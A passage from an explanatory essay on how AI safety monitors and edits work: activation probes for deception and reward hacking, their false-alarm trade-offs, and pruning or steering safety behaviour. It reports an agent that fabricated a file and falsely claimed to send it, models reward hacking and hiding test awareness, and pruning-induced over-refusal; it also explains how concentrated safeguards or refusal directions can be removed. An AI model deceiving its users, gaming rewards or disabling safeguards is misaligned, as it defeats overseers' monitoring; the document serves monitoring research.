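where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A neuron with a *d*′ of 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.56, which is close to guessing.

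Adding up *n* such neurons multiplies the difference between the averages by *n*. If the noise is independent across neurons, it partly cancels, so the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √*n*. The *d*′ of the sum is therefore √*n* times that of one neuron. For 100 neurons it is 2.0, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Neurons in one network share inputs, so their noise is often correlated. With a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the formula becomes

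*d*′ of the sum = *d*′ of one neuron × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

| Neurons added | *d*′ if independent | AUROC | *d*′ if *ρ* = 0.1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | above 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the noise in these neurons removes most of the benefit of adding up many neurons. The shared part of the noise never cancels, so the monitor can't do better than it would with ten independent neurons, however many it uses.

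That limit applies when the concept raises every neuron by the same amount. If it instead raises 50 of the neurons and lowers the other 50, subtracting the second group from the first preserves the signal and cancels the shared noise. With the same correlation of 0.1, this gives a *d*′ of 2.1 and an AUROC of 0.93. A linear probe can learn such weights from examples, so correlated noise hurts detection most when it moves the neurons in the same pattern as the concept does.

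A monitor that reads only the best neuron loses this redundancy. In the independent case, its AUROC is 0.56, compared with 0.92 for a monitor that reads all 100 neurons. Reading all 100 also makes the monitor tolerant of failures, since losing ten neurons lowers its AUROC only to 0.91. If the neurons were exact duplicates, including their noise, reading one would work as well as reading all 100.

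### Reading a direction

A probe on the residual stream benefits from this pooling without needing a list of neurons, because the stream already contains the sum of the neurons' outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, reading one direction at one layer takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. Reading all 459,000 feed-forward neurons would still add less than 0.01 percent to the model's computation, so saving computation is a poor reason to read only a few units.

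The need for labelled examples is a more serious constraint, since developers may have only a handful of confirmed cases of deception. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes with one to ten positive examples. One test used dishonest answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave under pressure to questions it had answered correctly without pressure. Training on 340 honest examples, rather than equal numbers of honest and dishonest ones, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.055 across the five best probes.

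Extra honest examples could help by reducing the variance of an estimated difference of means. With five honest and five dishonest examples, that variance is proportional to 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4. With 340 honest and five dishonest examples, it is proportional to 1/340 + 1/5, or 0.203, about half as much. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the five dishonest examples, so adding more honest ones would hardly help.

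Tyagi and Heimersheim ran a second test on spam, adding positive examples written by a language model. Adding a moderate number worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated examples. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so a handful of examples may not be enough for a subtler one.

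Google already uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes matched language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two methods, relying on the probe when its score was very low or very high and sending only the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

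*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that some probes read one middle layer, while Anthropic's misuse probes read all layers. A probe that works therefore doesn't show how many layers carry a concept.

Long inputs caused the most trouble for probe-based monitors. A probe produces a score for each token, and the monitor has to combine these scores. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in a prompt of 10,000. A monitor that averages the scores and uses a threshold suited to short prompts will miss the request in the long one.

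Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but it gives harmless tokens more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold by chance, about 1 percent of prompts with 100 tokens raise a false alarm, compared with 63 percent of prompts with 10,000. Kramár and colleagues tested a compromise that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

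Reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task, is closer to deception. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples also appears when models reward hack in realistic tasks. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found that its probes caught cases that other language models missed when they read the monitored models' written reasoning.

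To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activated it most, including a passage on computers designed to do well on speed tests and one on a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Both fit the label, but top examples alone can't reveal what the direction misses, as the monarch butterfly unit showed.

### Sparse probes against dense ones

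A designer can also train a probe on a few sparse autoencoder features instead of the full residual stream. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared the two for sycophancy in Gemma 2 models. The feature probe was less accurate but easier to interpret, because a few of its coefficients were large and the rest were near zero. The residual stream probe's coefficients were all small, with no outliers.

The stream's axes are largely arbitrary, so even a single strong direction would usually have small coefficients on all of them. The small coefficients are therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that most of the stream's activations carry little signal. The comparison shows which probe is easier to explain, but not how many components represent sycophancy.

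Moustafa and colleagues got similar AUROCs for deception from activations and features. At the default threshold, however, their logistic probes caught an average of 45 percent of lies using activations and 35 percent using features. They didn't report false alarms at that threshold, so the activation probes may have caught more lies partly because they raised alarms more readily.

The number of features a probe needs depends on the concept, but around 512 is a rough guide. Kantamneni and colleagues found, across more than 100 datasets, that the gains from adding features begin to level off at about that number, so Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their probes 1,024. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 512 is only about 3 percent, but it is still far too many for a person to inspect one by one.

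These results favour a dense probe for raising alerts. A sparse probe is more useful afterwards, when somebody needs to know what triggered an alert.

### Reading for many kinds of deception

If deception is many things, one probe will miss the kinds it wasn't trained on, as earlier transfer tests showed. Using several probes would cover more kinds, but their false alarms add up. If three independent probes each raise false alarms on 2 percent of turns, together they will raise them on 5.9 percent. Keeping the total at 2 percent requires a stricter threshold that limits each probe to about 0.7 percent, so each will catch fewer real cases. With 16 probes, one for each type in the taxonomy that Natarajan and colleagues used, the limit would be about 0.13 percent each.

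*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested probes on agents doing everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The agents faced pressures such as a conflicting order from a manager or a corrupted file. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created its own text file with the original name, emailed that file and reported that it had sent the label.

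A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It labelled misleading reports as falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a fact the agent knew and should have disclosed) or equivocation (evasive wording). Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each label. In the last column, an alarm from any of the three probes counts as a detection.

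| | Falsification probe | All three probes |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive runs tested | 37 | 39 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Caught at 2% false alarms | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Caught at 5% false alarms | 100% | 74.4% |

A monitor runs at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 runs at a 1 percent false alarm rate and 21 at 2 percent. With so few runs, the true detection rate at 2 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 71 percent.

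The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per turn would affect 28 percent of honest runs if turns were independent. The AUROC implies a lower figure, assuming it compares whole runs. In that case, a non-falsifying run scores higher than a falsifying run in at most 2.1 percent of such pairs. The 43 percent of falsifying runs below the threshold score lower than every non-falsifying run above it, so at most about 5 percent of non-falsifying runs can be above it (0.021 ÷ 0.43).

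Even 5 percent may be too many if deception is rare. In 10,000 runs with 100 falsifications, such a monitor would catch about 57 and could raise up to 480 false alarms. The monitor would therefore need a second stage, such as the language model that checks uncertain cases for Google's probes.

Adding the other two probes lowered detection at a 2 percent false-alarm rate from 21 of 37 runs to 14 of 39. Part of this drop may come from splitting the allowed false alarms among three probes. There were also few real examples for training the concealment and equivocation probes, so Zhang and colleagues added synthetic dialogues.

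The test also differs from ordinary monitoring because the probes read a different model from the one that deceived. Gemini models produced the runs, and the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The result shows that a model reading a deceptive report can represent something about the deception, but not whether Gemini represented its own report as false. The method is still useful in practice because it works on models whose activations are not public.

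Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues had reported better detection in 2025 with probes that read the deceiving model directly. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. Ordinary chat is probably an easier comparison than neutral turns from the same tasks, because a probe can separate chat from deception by subject or style. The gap between the two studies therefore doesn't show that detection has become worse.

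### Translating activations into text

Every probe is built to detect a concept that somebody chose in advance. Someone monitoring a model can instead translate its activations into text and read the result, without choosing a concept or deciding which view of localization is right.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built at Anthropic from two language models. The first turns an activation vector into a description, and the second reconstructs the vector from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain information about the vector. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested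 but didn't say so.

This method takes far more computation than a probe because both language models start as copies of the model under study. Generating a 100-token description takes about as much computation as generating 100 tokens of the model's own output. Unlike a probe, the method can also produce a fluent description that is wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

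Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations, by whatever method, is increasingly urgent for Anthropic. The company does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be its primary line of defence. His team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components, and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

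One reason for the change is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which leaves less for a monitor of written reasoning to find. But how far to trust the alternatives is still unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring, writes that many techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

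### What a designer can learn from a sparseness index

A sparseness index can give a rough idea of how many units a monitor should read, if it measures the concept's signal rather than overall activity. When units have independent noise, the square of the pooled *d*′ is the sum of the units' squared *d*′ values. The participation ratio of those squared values therefore estimates how many units share the signal.

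The estimate can be too low, however. Suppose one neuron has a *d*′ of 1 and 100 others have a *d*′ of 0.2, all with independent noise. The participation ratio of the squares is about 22:

| Neurons read | Pooled *d*′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest one | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The strongest one and 21 others | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| All 101 | 2.24 | 0.94 |

The index gives most of its weight to the strong neuron, although the weak ones together contribute four times as much to the squared *d*′. A designer should therefore start with 22 units and add more until detection on new examples stops improving. This also accounts for correlated noise, which the index leaves out.

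The same calculation can help with long inputs. If a probe's scores across the tokens of a harmful prompt have a participation ratio of about 10, the signal is concentrated in roughly ten tokens, and averaging over the whole prompt would dilute it.

No index can show whether the signal will hold for a new kind of deception. Two models could each have 100 neurons that separate invented facts from honest answers equally well, while only the first model's neurons also respond to false denials of knowledge. Every index computed on the invented facts would be the same for both models, but a monitor built from those neurons would catch false denials only in the first. To find out which kind of model they have, designers need to leave whole kinds of deception out of the monitor's training data and then test the monitor on them.

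## What each answer implies for editing a model

An edit changes a model's weights or activations to change its behaviour. It has to act on components that the behaviour depends on, and it should leave their other functions intact. Neuron D in the mail filter met the first condition, but it was active on every message, so switching it off in a larger system might have damaged other functions.

If a few neurons or weights carry a concept, an editor can change only those, and the side effects depend on what else they do. If the concept is a direction in the model's activations, the editor can change the activations along that direction, which also affects everything else that uses it. If a concept such as deception is many things, each kind of deception needs its own edit.

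### Where a concept is and where an edit works

A natural way to edit a model is to find where it stores something and change it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing. For a sentence such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to "Paris" so that the model no longer predicted "France", then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back.

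Next, they edited the feed-forward weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. One reason is that the average success score was above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, which left little to predict. But tracing was also a poor guide when they tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact.

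The residual stream helps to explain this. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the stream in favour of "France". An edit at layer 20 that adds 9 in favour of "Italy" changes the answer, even though layer 5, where the fact is stored, still adds its 4. Setting weights in layer 20 to zero, however, can't remove what layer 5 adds. That would explain why location hardly mattered for the edits Hase and colleagues made, while Orgad and colleagues found that pruning random weights did nothing to harmful output.

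Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used the 2023 model Alpaca 7B and chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple truth direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful than adding one at 16 random heads. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each as effective as an edit spread over all the attention layers. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can influence a behaviour, but not that the model stores the concept there.

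The best layer to steer also varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 42 percent of the way through three models and 67 percent of the way through Qwen2.5. Steering does not always work well in layers where a safety direction clearly separates the inputs. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that steering in layers 7 to 10 of a model's image-processing part could move the refusal rate from 84 percent to as low as 6 percent or as high as 96 percent. In layers 18 to 20, the same safety direction separated the inputs clearly, but steering along it barely changed refusals.

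### Removing a pathway and removing knowledge

Orgad and colleagues ran the best test of a sparse edit so far, pruning weights that support harmful replies but not ordinary ones. Harmful output fell sharply, and most other abilities survived. They used trivia accuracy to choose how many weights to prune, which partly explains why it survived. Maths, coding and reasoning played no part in that choice but also held up fairly well.

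Pruning hurt instruction following the most, apparently because it made the models too cautious. This fits the sharp rise in refusals of harmless financial questions. Some of the pruned weights probably suppress refusal in normal use. But refusal doesn't explain the whole effect of pruning. When the researchers prevented the pruned models from refusing, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text instead of usable instructions.

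Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored the harmful output. The set was far too small to teach the facts in harmful answers, so the models must have kept most of those facts. Some retrained models, however, gave answers that had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content.

Pruning therefore seems to have removed a pathway that turns the model's knowledge into harmful answers, while leaving most of the knowledge in place. To show that an edit removed knowledge, researchers would need to find that the edited model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. Removing knowledge would also have a drawback, because a model that no longer knows which household chemicals are dangerous to mix can't warn anyone against mixing them.

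The edit also has to keep working after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so Orgad and colleagues tested whether the edit holds up under it. The table gives the harmfulness of replies after this fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without pruning | Pruned before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.04 |
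| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Pruning lowered harmfulness in all three models, but by only about a third in the largest one. A developer who prunes a model and then adapts it to a new task would need to test it again.

### When other components compensate

Fine-tuning could restore a lost ability by moving the pruned weights away from zero or by training other weights to perform the same function. Holding the pruned weights at zero during fine-tuning would help distinguish between these explanations.

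Other components can also compensate without any training. Some substitutes are active all along, like neurons B and C in the mail filter, while others become more active only when another component fails. Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the stream along a refusal direction, and a later head adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5. Normally the later head adds 1. If a researcher removes the earlier head, the later one adds 5 and the total doesn't change. The earlier head then looks unimportant, although it normally supplies 4 of the 5.

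Other components may compensate for the ablated ones, so the damage that follows an ablation is what remains after any compensation. Researchers can check for this by recording the other components' activity before and after the ablation. There is little direct evidence on how often compensation happens with safety behaviours. If it is common, an edit to a few components could fail even when those components normally produce the behaviour.

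### Editing directions and features

Changing a direction in a model doesn't require finding every neuron that writes to it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried this on agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft, although there is only one. In five model families, shifting the activations along one direction at one layer made the agent act correctly on 72 to 100 percent of the requests it would otherwise have asked about. Shifting them along random directions changed at most one case.

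In four of the five families, the model already represented the request as clear, and changing that representation made no difference. Someone editing the model to improve its grasp of ambiguity would have been changing a part that already worked.

Steering lasts only while it is applied, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to build the change into the weights of the layers they had located. This worked reliably only in Qwen2.5 3B, where ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections did too much damage. In three other families ordinary fine-tuning was better, and in Phi-4 the result varied between runs. The researchers had written a rule in advance to predict which models would suit a localized edit, but it failed, and so did a revised version. An editor who has found a direction that controls a behaviour evidently still doesn't know which weights to change.

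Sparse autoencoder features might allow a more precise edit than a whole direction. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared the two by how much each changed refusal for a given amount of disturbance to the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a direction applied only at the features' own layer was more efficient than the features. The features looked more efficient than a direction applied at every layer, but that comparison was unfair because spreading the same total disturbance over all layers makes it weak at each one. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, features had a large advantage, but only against the direction applied at every layer.

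Which tool worked better also depended on the purpose of the edit. When the goal was to make a model refuse more, using the direction did less damage to other abilities. Luo and colleagues found that strong feature edits could produce incoherent text, which an automatic judge sometimes counted as harmful. A study that relies on such a judge may report a change in safety when the edit has only made the model's output incoherent.

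The most direct test of editing deception features used transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3 4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted withholding the word as deceptive and revealing it as honest. By tracing connections between features, they found 112 related to secrecy or concealment, and steered the ten that appeared most often.

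Turning the ten features down made every deceptive answer honest. Turning them up made 21 percent of the honest answers deceptive, but also made 50 percent of the deceptive answers honest. Features that simply controlled deception would not push answers in both directions when turned up, so some of the effect may be general disruption.

The steering was also very strong. Turning a feature up added five times its activation *x*, giving 6*x*, and turning it down subtracted the same amount, giving −4*x*. Turning a feature down therefore reversed it instead of removing it, so the test doesn't show that the model needs these features to keep a secret. Setting them to zero would be a better test.

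Turning down two of the ten features, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made every deceptive answer honest. Turning down other pairs from the ten did so for an average of 46 percent of the deceptive answers, which suggests that the effect is concentrated in those two features but not confined to them.

The side effects of suppressing these features depend on what they represent. An assistant that keeps a password secret, as instructed, is behaving properly, and the edit might make it reveal the password. All the tests used this kind of prompt, so they give no evidence about strategic deception or about what else the model would lose.

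### One edit for each kind

If what looks like one safety behaviour is really many, an edit to one of them may not affect the others. For example, models are often much safer in English than in languages with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for neurons in each language that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. These sets of neurons overlapped more between widely used languages than between the others. Amplifying the English set made the model safer in several languages, but the effect varied considerably.

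They therefore calculated a separate correction for the weights that feed the safety neurons. It is the edit *E* that minimizes

‖*XE* − *D*‖² + *γ*‖*HE*‖² + *λ*‖*E*‖².

Here *X* holds the neurons' inputs on harmful requests in the weaker language, and *H* holds their inputs on harmless requests. *D* is the gap between the neurons' current responses to the harmful requests and their responses to the same requests in English. The three terms close this gap, preserve the responses to harmless requests and keep the edit small, and *γ* and *λ* set the balance between them. A formula gives the best *E*, so the method needs no training.

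Editing a neuron's weights can change its response to harmful requests without changing its response to harmless ones. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which are (1, 0) for harmless requests and (1, 1) for harmful ones, and the edit must raise its response to harmful requests by 2. Adding (0, 2) to the weights does this and leaves the response to harmless requests unchanged. If harmful requests produced (1, 0.1) instead, the edit would have to be (0, 20), and tiny variations in the second input would then cause large changes in the response. Sparing harmless requests without this sensitivity therefore requires a model that already represents harmful and harmless requests differently enough.

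The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests led to unsafe answers before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6, 0 | 149, 81 | 179, 144 | 109, 115 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6, 4 | 79, 34 | 110, 65 | 39, 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16, 3 | 39, 9 | 98, 60 | 48, 24 |

The edit helped in most cases, but Bengali answers stayed far less safe than English ones, and Hebrew answers became slightly worse in both Llama models. Combining the edit with existing multilingual safety training worked better, and reduced unsafe Bengali answers in Qwen2.5 7B from 98 to 11.

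General knowledge scores hardly changed in most models. The term that protects harmless requests seems to help preserve general abilities. Without it, the edited Llama 3.2 1B was about as safe but solved 11 percent of maths problems instead of 18. Tests of maths and knowledge don't measure over-refusal, which was the main side effect of pruning in Orgad and colleagues' study.

The edit changed few neurons and needed few dimensions. Limiting it to four dimensions worked about as well as allowing 512, so the first two views can both describe this edit.

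### Easy to correct or hard to break

A concentrated mechanism is easier to correct than a spread one, but it is also easier to break. Suppose a model refuses a request when the total signal from its safety neurons exceeds 5:

| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | 5 | 100 |
| Signal from each | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total signal | 10 | 10 |
| Neurons whose loss stops refusals | 3 | 50 |

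If a model refuses too often, an editor might need to change only a few neurons to weaken a concentrated safeguard, but dozens to weaken one that is spread out. Each of those neurons may have other functions, so editing the spread-out safeguard is likely to cause more side effects. For the same reasons, a concentrated safeguard is probably easier for someone to disable.

Current safeguards seem closer to concentrated than spread out. In experiments that transplanted weights between models, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusal depended mostly on feed-forward layers, particularly layers 8 to 11. The paper suggests this may be why small changes to a model can undo its safety training.

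Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread the safeguard over more neurons. They identified the neurons that a model's safety behaviour depended on most, then trained the model to prefer safe answers while switching those neurons off in stages, starting with the most important. By the end of training, all of these neurons were off, so other components had to compensate for the model to behave safely. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then switched the original neurons back on, leaving the model with both the old safeguard and the new one.

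To test the result, they searched each trained model again for its most important safety neurons and switched those off. In a separate test, they removed the refusal direction. The table shows how harmful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, first for the original model and then for the trained one.

| Model | Safety neurons switched off | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
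|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.08 | 2%, 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.05 | 5%, 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.57, 0.30 | 4%, 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.70, 0.09 | 3%, 1% |

Switching off three times as many neurons raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The trained models also resisted misleading prompts better, although the training included no such prompts. Scores on most tests of general ability changed by less than four percentage points, and TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points.

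Further safety training alone might have produced some of this improvement. In Gemma 2 2B, the same training lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23, so both the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule matter.

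The over-refusal figures are less certain. They come from only 100 harmless requests, and the training data included 150 others from the same collection. The models might refuse harmless requests more often when those requests are less similar to the training data.

The results for the refusal direction matter because spreading a safeguard over more neurons may not protect it from every kind of damage. If all 100 neurons in the example write along one direction, removing that direction disables all of them. The trained models also resisted this kind of removal, so their safeguards probably use more than one direction. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko inferred the spread of the new safeguards from the models' resistance to damage instead of measuring it, and they did not study fine-tuning attacks.

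Ideally, a developer would want harmful abilities to be concentrated and safeguards to be spread out. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that safety training already helps concentrate harmful abilities, since the weights for harmful text became easier to separate from those for other abilities during training. *Addition by Subtraction* makes progress on spreading out safeguards. Neither study tested whether one model can have both properties. A widely spread safeguard would also be harder to adjust if it made the model refuse the wrong requests.
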